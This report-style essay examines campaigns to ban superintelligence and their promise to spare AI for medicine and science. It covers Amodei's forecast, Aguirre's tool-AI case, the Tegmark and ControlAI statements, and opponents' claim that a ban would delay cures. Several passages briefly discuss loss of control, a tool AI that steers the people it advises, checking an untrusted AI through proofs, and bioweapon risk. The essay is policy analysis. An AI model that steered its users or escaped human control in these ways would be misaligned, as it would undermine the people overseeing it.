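# The promise to spare medicine and science in campaigns to ban superintelligence

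## The claim that banning superintelligence would block cures

Campaigners against superintelligence use the word to mean AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some organisations want governments to prohibit its development. The most visible is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies and launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The campaigners tell the public that medicine and science would keep the AI they need. Their opponents answer that a ban would delay or prevent cures.

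Cancer kills almost ten million people a year. If a future AI system could find a treatment that prevents most of those deaths, but governments banned building it for fear of what else it might do, a patient who died of cancer five years into the ban might otherwise have lived. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, which is critical of the AI industry, states the conclusion as bluntly as the industry's supporters do, saying that whoever wants to slow the technology "is essentially letting people die". Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved.

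The cures objection is the argument that banning or slowing advanced AI would block or delay medical breakthroughs. It assumes that the forbidden system could produce the cure and that the systems still allowed could not produce it nearly as soon. Harris, who sets out the argument in order to dispute it, doubts that the technology can do what its makers promise. The organisations behind the ban focus more on disputing the second assumption. They say publicly that medical and scientific AI would belong to a carve-out, meaning a class of systems that a ban would still permit. This report calls that public statement the carve-out message.

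### Andreessen's accusation and Amodei's numbers

Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the objection most harshly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, posted on 16 October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He said medicine was in "the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could do together. He did not estimate how many lives were at stake or explain how AI's output would become a working drug. Because he sees AI as "a universal problem solver", he did not distinguish between kinds of AI, and his condemnation covers slowing protein software as well as slowing superintelligence.

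The day after Marc Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, a Fortune columnist (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. This was an early version of the answer that a ban could spare both fields. It was a little hasty, because that March the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their largest general models, with no exception for models that might be useful to doctors. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the manifesto on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), its podcast episode on the text.

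Unlike Andreessen, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a timeline. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

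Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could multiply that rate by ten. The same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests to him that a shortage of skill limits progress. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Because most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, a large population of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. He does not predict a hundredfold speed-up because cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

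Dario Amodei is less worried about clinical trials than most people are. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so regulators need huge studies to detect the effect, whereas they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks that compressing decades of progress into a few years might cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

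Amodei admits that the list rests on no rigorous method. The tenfold figure is also less certain than it looks. If a few people make most of the discoveries, the reason may be that skill is scarce, as he thinks, or that a few laboratories hold the money and the instruments. In the second case, extra intelligence would help less. According to a summary by the aggregator goargulaainews (2026), Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a June 2026 essay for The Atlantic that trials, finite biological data and the ethics of experimenting on people constrain cancer research in ways that do not apply to chess or coding.

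Still, his forecast makes it possible to estimate how long a ban would delay cures. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2030 and, at the low end of his range, compress fifty years of progress into five to ten. A treatment that human researchers would have reached unaided in 2080 would then arrive between 2035 and 2040. A five-year ban would delay it by about five years, and a permanent ban by forty or more. The effect on patients therefore depends heavily on whether the ban is temporary or permanent, a distinction that people on both sides tend to overlook.

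Amodei did not write the essay to argue against a ban, and he does not oppose every slowdown. In his January 2026 sequel on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked for limited rules now and stronger ones if better evidence of danger appears. By the autumn he was calling for slower gains in capability, according to Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writing in Townhall. Thayer accepts the promise of cures but criticizes the delivery, writing that two years after the essay, Americans may fairly ask which diseases AI has cured. Instead of a ban, he wants developers to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users, with a cure for cancer as the national goal.

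The most awkward part of Amodei's essay for a ban on superintelligence is the kind of AI he describes. He expects a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than "merely a tool to analyze data".

### Where the word "tool" came from

People on both sides use several terms loosely. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. General-purpose AI, such as large language models like ChatGPT, handles many kinds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence outperforms all humans by a significant margin. The term "tool AI" describes a system's relation to people more than its level of ability. It means AI that stays under human control and serves human use, as opposed to an autonomous, general, superhuman system.

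Amodei's "powerful AI" falls between AGI and superintelligence, but closer to the latter. His definition requires superiority to humans in "most relevant fields", while the Statement's requires it in "essentially all cognitive tasks". A ban on superintelligence might therefore not strictly forbid the AI his forecast depends on, though it is hard to imagine the signatories wanting to allow what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

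The idea of tool AI goes back to an argument among people who worried about advanced AI long before the public did. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on the forum LessWrong why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on making advanced AI safe. One of his complaints, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was that the institute's staff neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both, he wrote, first calculate which action would maximise some quantity given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool only shows the user a summary of the calculation. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Karnofsky thought that programmers could build even an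 AGI this way, as a "tool-AGI" that would advise its users but not act on its own advice.

The institute's side answered that giving advice is also an action. A system that chooses its answers by their effect on the reader may end up steering the reader, and people can't check some answers by reasoning alone. If the system outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, no human can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could still make the protein and test it, so the difficulty of checking answers seems to matter less in drug discovery than in most fields.

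Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, made a more practical criticism in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One of his examples of a tool is medical: software learns from chemical structures which ones made useful drugs, it sorts new candidates, and doctors run the trials. He expects agents to outperform such tools for two reasons. A human who has to approve every step slows the process down, and a system that can choose its own experiments learns more from less data. The second reason is close to Amodei's case for the virtual biologist. Gwern adds that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can also decline to act. But he is describing which systems people will prefer when nothing stops them, and a prohibition is meant to override that preference. If he is right, the line between tools and agents is hard to enforce, but not necessarily impossible.

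The term "tool AI" had changed meaning by the time campaigners took it up. Karnofsky's tool could be an AGI, while theirs is what humanity should build instead of one. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, told the Web Summit in Lisbon on 12 November 2024 that tool AI could deliver an inspiring future as long as nobody builds AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* reports that he asked the audience who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many hands went up. He then asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it, and saw no hands. This is poor evidence about opinion, since hardly anyone would say yes to the second question. But it does show how the carve-out message works on listeners. Tegmark asks about the benefit and the danger separately, so nobody has to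 say how much of the benefit they would give up to avoid the danger.

His technical proposal is less clear-cut than the show of hands, because somebody would first need a powerful but untrusted AI. People would write a specification for the tool, and the AI would write the code along with a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could trust the tool without trusting the AI.

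Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and cofounder of the same institute, gave the fullest statement of the campaigners' version in *Keep the Future Human*, published on 5 March 2025. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three, and he writes that it "can revolutionize medicine". Karnofsky's tool-AGI, which is general and highly intelligent but has no autonomy, would not be an AGI by this definition and might well count as a tool. Aguirre's proposed remedies would affect more than AGI as he defines it, because he wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Computation is a precursor, meaning a system, trait or resource that could lead to superintelligence, and a cap on it would limit a large medical model as much as any other model of that size.

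The usual example of a medical tool is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Campaigners cite it because it is narrow, takes no actions in the world and won its creators a Nobel Prize, so it seems to prove that AI can advance medicine without being general or autonomous. Amodei also calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", but he sees its success as a first sign of what a far more general system could do.

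### From a pause to a prohibition

Between 2023 and 2026 the campaigners' demands grew stricter and their promise to medicine more explicit. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months, and added only that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. In March 2025 Aguirre asked governments to close off both AGI and superintelligence until humanity has the scientific understanding and the institutions to proceed safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, of 22 October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and it opens with the health benefits that AI tools may bring. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom followed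 in September 2026, and they define superintelligence differently from the Statement. The Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date, so a patient could face either the five-year wait or the forty-year one.

### Two views of the promise

The defusing claim is that promising to spare medicine and science makes the objection that a ban would block cures unpersuasive. The exposure claim is that the promise draws attention to the line between banned and permitted work, which opponents can contest.

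If the promise to spare medicine overcomes the objection about cures, people who hear it along with a proposal to ban superintelligence should support the ban more than people who hear the proposal alone. The difference should be largest among people who hesitate because of concerns about health, and most of it should remain after an opponent brings up cures. In public debate, opponents would probably drop the subject and argue about something else, such as competition with China.

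If the exposure claim is true, opponents would probably quote the promise and ask which systems it covers. They might ask whether a general-purpose model that reads scans for one customer and plans experiments for another counts as a tool, and who decides. People who hear the promise and then this attack should support the ban less than people who hear the ban proposed without the promise and then the simple objection that it would block cures. Legislators would spend their hearings on the wording of the exemption, and companies would ask for a wider one.

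The fact that opponents mention cures is not evidence for either view, because Andreessen made his accusation two years before the Statement and would presumably have made it whatever the campaigners promised. Both views could be right about different audiences, since a voter may hear only the promise, while a legislative committee will certainly hear the reply too. An experiment that stops after the promise can only detect reassurance. To test the exposure claim, researchers need another group of people who hear the promise and then hear an opponent attack the line.

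## Why campaigners say medicine does not need superintelligence

People who sign the Statement on Superintelligence endorse a single sentence, which calls for a prohibition and does not mention medicine. Health appears only in a context paragraph above it, where the Future of Life Institute writes that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" and then that companies want to build superintelligence "alongside tools".

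The prohibition therefore protects medicine only through its definition of superintelligence. AlphaFold does not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a government could adopt the prohibition word for word without restricting AlphaFold. An exemption would protect a medical system even if it met the definition, much as some countries ban a narcotic but let hospitals give it to patients. The signatories ask for no exemption, so a company that built a superintelligence purely to look for cancer drugs would still break the law.

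Relying on the definition means that nobody has to decide which systems are medical, and a company can't escape the ban by selling its model to hospitals. But the institute never explains what it means by "tools", so someone who thinks of AlphaFold and someone who thinks of ChatGPT can both agree with the paragraph.

The word "alongside" also suggests that the companies make tools and superintelligence as separate products, and at least one prominent campaigner disagrees. Malo Bourgon, who wants an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he called today's chatbots a stepping stone to superintelligence. If he is right, governments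 that prohibit the development of superintelligence will at some point have to stop a series of general-purpose models that medical researchers are also using.

### What the signatories said at the launch

The institute made a fuller promise in its press release. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote that "rather than slowing down AI development" the signatories wanted controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. Hardin wrote the release for the launch on 22 October 2025, though the institute's website now dates it 27 March 2026. People who signed the Statement did not sign the release, so the call for more medical tools comes from the institute and from individual signatories whose remarks Hardin collected.

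Those remarks are much more explicit about medicine than the Statement. Anthony Aguirre said that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but that companies are racing toward AI designed to replace people. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, asked for rapid development of tools "that help cure diseases" and called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also called superintelligence completely unnecessary and said controllable tools would bring AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely", so in his view patients would gain from the prohibition.

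The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also wanted tools that help cure diseases, but he objected to a different kind of AI, one that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising. He said this is what the companies mean by superintelligence. A chatbot that keeps teenagers online to show them advertisements falls far short of the Statement's definition. His contrast is probably easier for the public to accept, since hardly anyone wants more advertising, but a ban on superintelligence would not prevent most of what he complains about.

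Other signatories did not claim that superintelligence is unnecessary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that systems better than most people at most cognitive tasks could arrive within a few years and help solve major global problems. He called for research into AI that is incapable of harming people, in order to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

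Moore says patients will never need superintelligence, while Bengio says they might benefit from it later, once scientists can make it safe. The prohibition takes nothing from patients if Moore is right, but it may delay that benefit by several years if Bengio is right. Hardin's assurance that nobody is asking to slow AI down fits Moore's view much better than Bengio's.

Hardin also defined superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans "at most cognitive tasks". This definition omits "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most". Amodei's powerful AI might fall outside the Statement's definition, but it would be less likely to fall outside Hardin's.

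Max Tegmark had drawn the contrast a year earlier with his show of hands in Lisbon. Nextgov reported that in the same talk he answered critics who think nobody can separate beneficial AI from harmful AI. He compared their argument to a claim that biotechnology, including human cloning, must stay completely unregulated or society would lose vaccines. He said nobody would believe that claim, because companies respond to safety standards by making medicines that meet them. He thinks people should be equally sceptical when told that they can't have AI tools without unregulated AGI.

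The comparison with human cloning shows that a government can forbid one practice without ruining the rest of a field. But vaccine makers never needed cloned humans, whereas drug researchers may well want the large general models that lead towards AGI. Tegmark also switches between two kinds of rule. A drug company can sell its product once it meets a safety standard. Under the Statement, an AI company can't meet the conditions for superintelligence by improving its own product, because it has to wait for a scientific consensus and public approval.

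A few days after the launch, he told a radio interviewer that most people want AI tools, which humans can by definition control. His first example, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, was a tool for curing cancer. This definition excludes any system that escapes human control, but it doesn't establish whether a system good enough to cure cancer would be a tool.

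### What the other campaigns promise

The Future of Life Institute puts health first in its reassurance. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies lawmakers for a ban, changes its reassurance with the audience. Its *Campaign Statement*, the version for members of the UK parliament, mentions "Specialised AIs - such as those advancing science and medicine" just before the warning about superintelligence. But the benefits it lists are growth, innovation and public services, with no mention of cures. "Specialised" is also narrower than "tools", since it covers protein software, but a general-purpose model that helps a chemist read the literature is hard to call specialised.

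Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, left medicine out of his September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He describes AI in general as vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. He says that the draft bill ControlAI has shared with congressional offices in Washington would let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. That emphasis makes sense for American legislators, whose first question is likely to be about China. ControlAI's statement for German lawmakers offers only one sentence of reassurance, "Many AI systems are benign", and gives no example. It also calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement, presumably because someone adapted it from a Canadian text.

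Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the UK bill in September 2026, told parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but that superintelligent AI "is different" because it would not be a tool. His bill would also restrict precursors to superintelligence, which he did not mention in that sentence.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, make no promise to spare medicine or science. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out a ban, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. It does not mention medicine, science or any exempt use. When they announced the bill on 3 September 2026, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders,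 Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they mentioned biology only as a danger, warning that AI had helped create new viruses and could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions. When they introduced the bill later that month, Casar said it would also halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

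Sanders and Casar also want the ban to be permanent, whereas the Statement includes conditions for lifting it. On Amodei's forecast, a permanent ban is the kind that could delay a treatment by decades. Their campaign therefore asks patients to give up the most and does the least to reassure them. The two politicians may have judged that voters who are angry at technology companies don't need reassurance, or they may not yet have met the objection that a ban would delay treatments. If promising to spare medicine does defuse that objection, Sanders and Casar should eventually lose support that the Future of Life Institute keeps.

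PauseAI, a network of volunteers that wants governments to pause the most advanced AI, reassures people without naming any particular use of AI. PauseAI's *FAQ* says the organisation would ban only the development of the largest general-purpose systems, so almost all existing AI and most future models would stay legal. The organisation describes many of its members as techno-optimists who were excited about AI before they came to fear it, but it doesn't discuss cures. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter reassured people in similarly general terms. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that people could go on using products already on the market.

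Opponents have less to attack in PauseAI's version because it makes no claim about what the AI systems that remained legal could achieve. It is also clearer about what would become illegal. A drug researcher who reads it learns that the next large general model would be unavailable, and has to decide for herself whether she needs it.

Bourgon comes closest to answering the cures objection directly. The host, Spencer Greenberg, posed it as a dilemma. If the technology is weak, it won't end the world, and if it is strong, stopping it might deprive humanity of a superintelligent scientist who cures most or all diseases. Bourgon said this possible loss weighs on him. He thinks a superintelligence people could steer would be the greatest thing humanity could do for its future, and he wants that future. He opposes the race because he puts the chance of a terrible outcome at perhaps 25% on some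 days and 75% on others, and he regards even the lower number as unacceptable when everyone would share the risk.

Bourgon does not think that AlphaFold, self-driving cars or present chatbots threaten human existence, and he wants much of that work to go on. But he told Clearer Thinking that stopping the race "will forgo some benefits" that could have come before the really dangerous systems. Nobody knows at what level of capability the danger starts, so a careful government has to stop early, and some of what it stops would have been harmless and useful. Hardin's press release does not acknowledge any such loss. Bourgon also thinks that governments once made the mistake his critics fear. He calls the slowing of nuclear power a tragedy that deprived humanity of a huge benefit without good reason.

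Later in the interview he said that an AI better than any human at developing cancer cures could also build dangerous bioweapons. That danger comes from the medical skill itself, so it would remain even if the system were a perfectly obedient tool. Sanders and Casar share this worry. Even if a ban spared every medical tool, governments would still have a reason to restrict the most capable ones.

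### Aguirre's case that tools are enough

Anthony Aguirre gives the reasoning behind the slogans in *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he defines AGI. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and he wants them carefully managed. He warns that tools are not automatically safe, and compares the difference between a tool and AGI to that between a chainsaw and a pet tiger.

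If he is right about the danger, medicine could still use many kinds of AI. Doctors could consult what he calls an oracle, a capable general system that answers questions but takes no actions. Laboratories could use programs that outperform humans at narrow tasks, or general assistants that work at about human level. Developers could also connect several of these into a larger system, as long as people can monitor and understand how the parts work together.

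But Aguirre admits in a footnote that the three properties are hard to separate, because pushing very hard on one tends to raise the others. He suspects that developers may struggle to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His suggested remedies include training the system to plan poorly and building an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be awkward for medicine, because chemists need to ask which compound to make next and doctors need to ask how to treat a patient. The restriction that partly made it safe would also stop it from being useful to them.

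Aguirre's next premise is that narrow systems already beat humans. Earlier, Keep The Future Human argues more generally that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably devise a score and train a narrow system to do it better. Such systems can also need little computation. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so even a strict cap on computation would leave room for thousands of systems like AlphaFold.

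The premise is strong for tasks whose results can be scored. AlphaFold's developers could compare predicted protein shapes with shapes measured in laboratories. Nobody has a comparable score for "cure Alzheimer's disease", where researchers learn whether a treatment works only years later, after trials in patients. Aguirre describes a similar difficulty with driving, which looks like a narrow task. Fairly small systems can drive fairly reliably, he says, but reaching the reliability that safety demands takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Treating a sick person is probably more like driving than like predicting a protein's shape.

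His partial solution is to mix the two kinds of AI. A developer with a fixed amount of computation could use half for general training and half for a narrow range of tasks. The result would be superhuman in its speciality and have nearly human general knowledge. This seems to be the most promising kind of medical system his proposal would allow, although it is also a step towards combining two of the three properties.

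Aguirre then argues that human researchers with such tools can do the work. He writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist because "we have those!" Medicine, he argues, already has biologists and chemists who want powerful tools, so it does not need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". This looks like a reply to Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter. Aguirre also thinks people have barely begun to use the AI they have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who guessed that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger model. But Webb was talking about the whole economy, and rolling out an existing technology is different from discovering a new drug.

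Whether researchers with tools are enough depends on what holds medicine back. If it is a shortage of brilliant scientists, as Amodei believes, a million artificial ones would help far more than better software for the existing ones. If it is slow trials and scarce data, as Pierson argues, artificial scientists would have to wait for the same trials, and patients would lose little from the prohibition. Doubts about AI's power to cure disease therefore support Aguirre's case, though he makes little use of them. But they also weaken his own promise, because tool AI will not revolutionise medicine either if trials are the obstacle.

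Aguirre's last premise is that humanity can wait for AGI even if it would bring some enormous benefit that no tool can provide. People could still have that benefit later, once somebody can build AGI in a guaranteed safe way, and "almost everyone" would share in it. If companies rush and fail, nobody gets anything. He thinks waiting is by far the better bet because extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent.

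This is the hardest part of his argument to dismiss, because it holds even if tools turn out to be disappointing. It does assume that rushing carries a substantial risk, which Andreessen would reject outright, and that the wait will end. Aguirre wants a guarantee of safety first, and scientists might take a very long time to provide one. If they never do, the benefit would never arrive. The word "almost" also covers the people who die during the wait.

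All of this assumes that the tools are manageable, and Aguirre's answer to that is "a clear...maybe". He wants people to make the important decisions, and if a system acts on its own, he wants its developers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and to justify that figure. A company that runs a robotic laboratory overnight would need such a guarantee. He also wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models publicly, because users can remove the safety measures. Those restrictions could be a problem for university laboratories that depend on free models. He expects the tools to be manageable only while they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of March 2025. Moore asks for rapid development of powerful tools, which is more than Aguirre offers.

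### The missing concession

Aguirre concedes that without AGI "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that new treatments would be of little use if unstable AI led to a global war or a collapse of society, and that humans with AI tools deserve to try first. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes that humanity "may lose surprisingly little".

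Aguirre concedes slightly less than he seems to. He pairs the cure for all diseases with immortality, which makes the loss seem decades away. But medicine will cure diseases one at a time, and if the last cure comes later, some of the earlier ones probably will too. He does not say how long the delay would be.

Neither the Statement nor the launch release contains a sentence like this, although Aguirre cofounded the institute behind both and had published the book seven months earlier. Brevity is part of the reason. The institute also wants the Statement to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Signatories who believe superintelligence is completely unnecessary, as Moore and Harari do, could hardly sign a sentence about the cures it would have brought sooner. Leaving out the concession allows them and Bengio to sign the same statement.

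Campaigners may also believe that they have no downside to disclose, because a ban delays cures only if building superintelligence would have produced them sooner. Someone who expects companies to lose control of a superintelligence expects a catastrophe instead. Bourgon reasons partly this way when he says that the present race will probably leave nobody around to enjoy the benefits.

The remaining explanation is tactical, since opponents would be eager to quote a campaigner who admits that cures will take longer. But Aguirre's admission has been public since March 2025, so leaving it out of the short texts protects the campaign only from opponents who have not read him. The others can quote him against Hardin's phrase "rather than slowing down AI development", and the contrast makes the campaign look less honest than either text does alone. Bourgon's interview is a two-sided message, meaning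 one that mentions the opposing argument, and it is hard to embarrass him with an admission he volunteers. However, he had more than an hour to explain it, while a petition has a few lines.

The omission would matter less if the institute had said only that AI tools may bring health, which is cautious and probably true. Hardin's claim that development would not slow is harder to defend, at least for medicine. Aguirre could reply that he wants to redirect AI rather than slow it, and he does expect companies to invest in smaller, better and more specialised systems. But he uses the word "longer" for the time the cures themselves would take.

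### Why a coalition might need the promise anyway

The best reason for campaigners to mention medicine is to win the support of politicians who like AI, more than to persuade opponents. Campaigners need those votes to pass a ban, since most governments strongly favor AI. A politician who has spent years promising that AI will improve hospitals would contradict herself by joining a campaign against AI, but she can join one that opens by saying the same thing.

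LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece for readers close to Britain's governing party, starts from the government's view that AI will raise growth and speed up medical advances. It then says Britain needs AI "we can leverage as tools" before objecting that the leading companies are building something else. Sobel used almost the same phrase about tools when he introduced his bill nine months later. In January 2026 a peer who urged the government to act on superintelligence first congratulated it on a new scheme for AI experts in the public services, then told the House of Lords, "I am no Luddite when it comes to AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A line about science and medicine gives people who expect to be called Luddites the answer they need before they sign anything.

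ControlAI's results in parliament fit this account. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed its statement, which praises specialised AI for science and medicine, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a comparison of British campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI had recruited them in less than a year and a half, mostly by contacting people who did not know the organisation. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, who would presumably have found it hard to sign a text that treated all AI as a threat.

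The promise may also make it easier for religious conservatives to support a ban. At the launch, Moore and Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, both spoke of AI's power to heal or relieve suffering. Care for the sick is a religious duty for them, and they could not easily back a proposal that seemed to abandon it. The Statement's signatories also include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People with such different politics can agree on little more than a short sentence that threatens nothing they value.

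A promise to spare medicine might also divide the industry. A hospital software company or a biotechnology firm has little reason to spend money fighting a ban that does not affect its products. If medical companies did not oppose the ban, the large AI laboratories would lose their most sympathetic allies. Aguirre also appeals to the self-interest of investors, warning venture capitalists that AGI would eat all their startups "as a snack".

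On this view the campaign would need the promise even if it persuaded nobody who raises the cures objection. The list of 125 parliamentarians is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they all saw the line about medicine and nobody knows how many would have signed without it. The statement they signed is also much easier to support because it asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI's German statement lacks the medical line and its page names only one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, but that may be because ControlAI started later in Germany. The Statement had 71,390 signatures in July 2026, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the total doesn't show which words attracted people.

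The coalition also depends on leaving "tool" undefined. Moore wants powerful tools quickly, Gordon-Levitt wants the companies to stop building products that exploit children, Bengio wants to reach superintelligence safely, and Aguirre wants caps on computation. They could all accept the Statement because they did not have to choose among these aims. Lawmakers drafting a bill would have to define which systems stay legal, and a definition that satisfies Aguirre may be too strict for Moore.

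## Why opponents say a ban would delay cures

Most opponents of a ban object to it before lawmakers have defined which AI systems count as tools. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued against a ban in the magazine The Dispatch in December 2025, six weeks after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. According to the foundation's summary of his article, prohibiting advanced AI "would halt scientific progress" and break with an American tradition of leaving people free to think and innovate. He argued that today's AI systems are powerful tools rather than autonomous threats, and that they already drive breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. Instead of a ban, he wanted the government to monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

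Max Tegmark could agree with much of this. The systems that Castro credits with breakthroughs already exist, and the Statement would not affect them. Patients would lose something only if the next breakthroughs required a superintelligence, or if a ban on superintelligence also stopped ordinary improvements, and the summary contains no argument for either claim.

On 3 September 2026, the day Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill, Castro called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake in a statement that ITIF published. He said that more capable systems could accelerate medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. He also said that these benefits are "already tangible" while the worst risks are speculative, and that China would carry on regardless.

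The word "advances" accurately describes what the bill would stop, but not what the Statement would, since the Statement prohibits only superintelligence. Besides the ban, Sanders and Casar want a pause on all advanced AI development, and their definition of superintelligence covers systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A drug company hoping to use the next large general model would have to wait. The sponsors' summary doesn't promise to spare medicine, so Castro isn't ignoring such a promise, but he gives no example of a treatment that needs a more capable system.

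Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay published three days after the Statement, reproduces the call for a prohibition but omits the paragraph above it about AI tools. The essay mentions medicine once, among the things companies expect to make money from. The author believes that humanity has a cosmic duty to create superintelligent "mind children", so an assurance about medicine would probably not have changed the author's position.

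### The viruses that alarmed Sanders

Cures and weapons can come from the same research, and the two sides sometimes cite the same experiment. In the summer of 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asking for a pause on AI development, in part because a Stanford University team had announced that it had synthesized new viruses with the help of AI.

Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cited the same announcement to argue against the pause. The team's paper reports that the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Doctors might one day use such viruses against drug-resistant infections. He wrote that pausing AI would stop breakthroughs like this one and hold back new businesses, public services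 and farming.

Londoño's argument is better than Castro's because it rests on a result that anyone can look up. But he was arguing against a pause on AI development, and his example is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence, because the Stanford team got its result without superintelligence. He also doesn't discuss the trials that come between killing bacteria and curing an infected patient.

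A reply to Andrea Miotti of ControlAI in the magazine Persuasion argued that the same future AI that could design a virus could also design a universal vaccine. Malo Bourgon accepts this premise and has given the same warning about an AI that excels at cancer cures. The two sides agree about the technology but disagree about which use would come first. Opponents of a ban have a strong case if the vaccine is ready before anyone releases a virus, but if an attacker moves first, the vaccine may come too late for many people.

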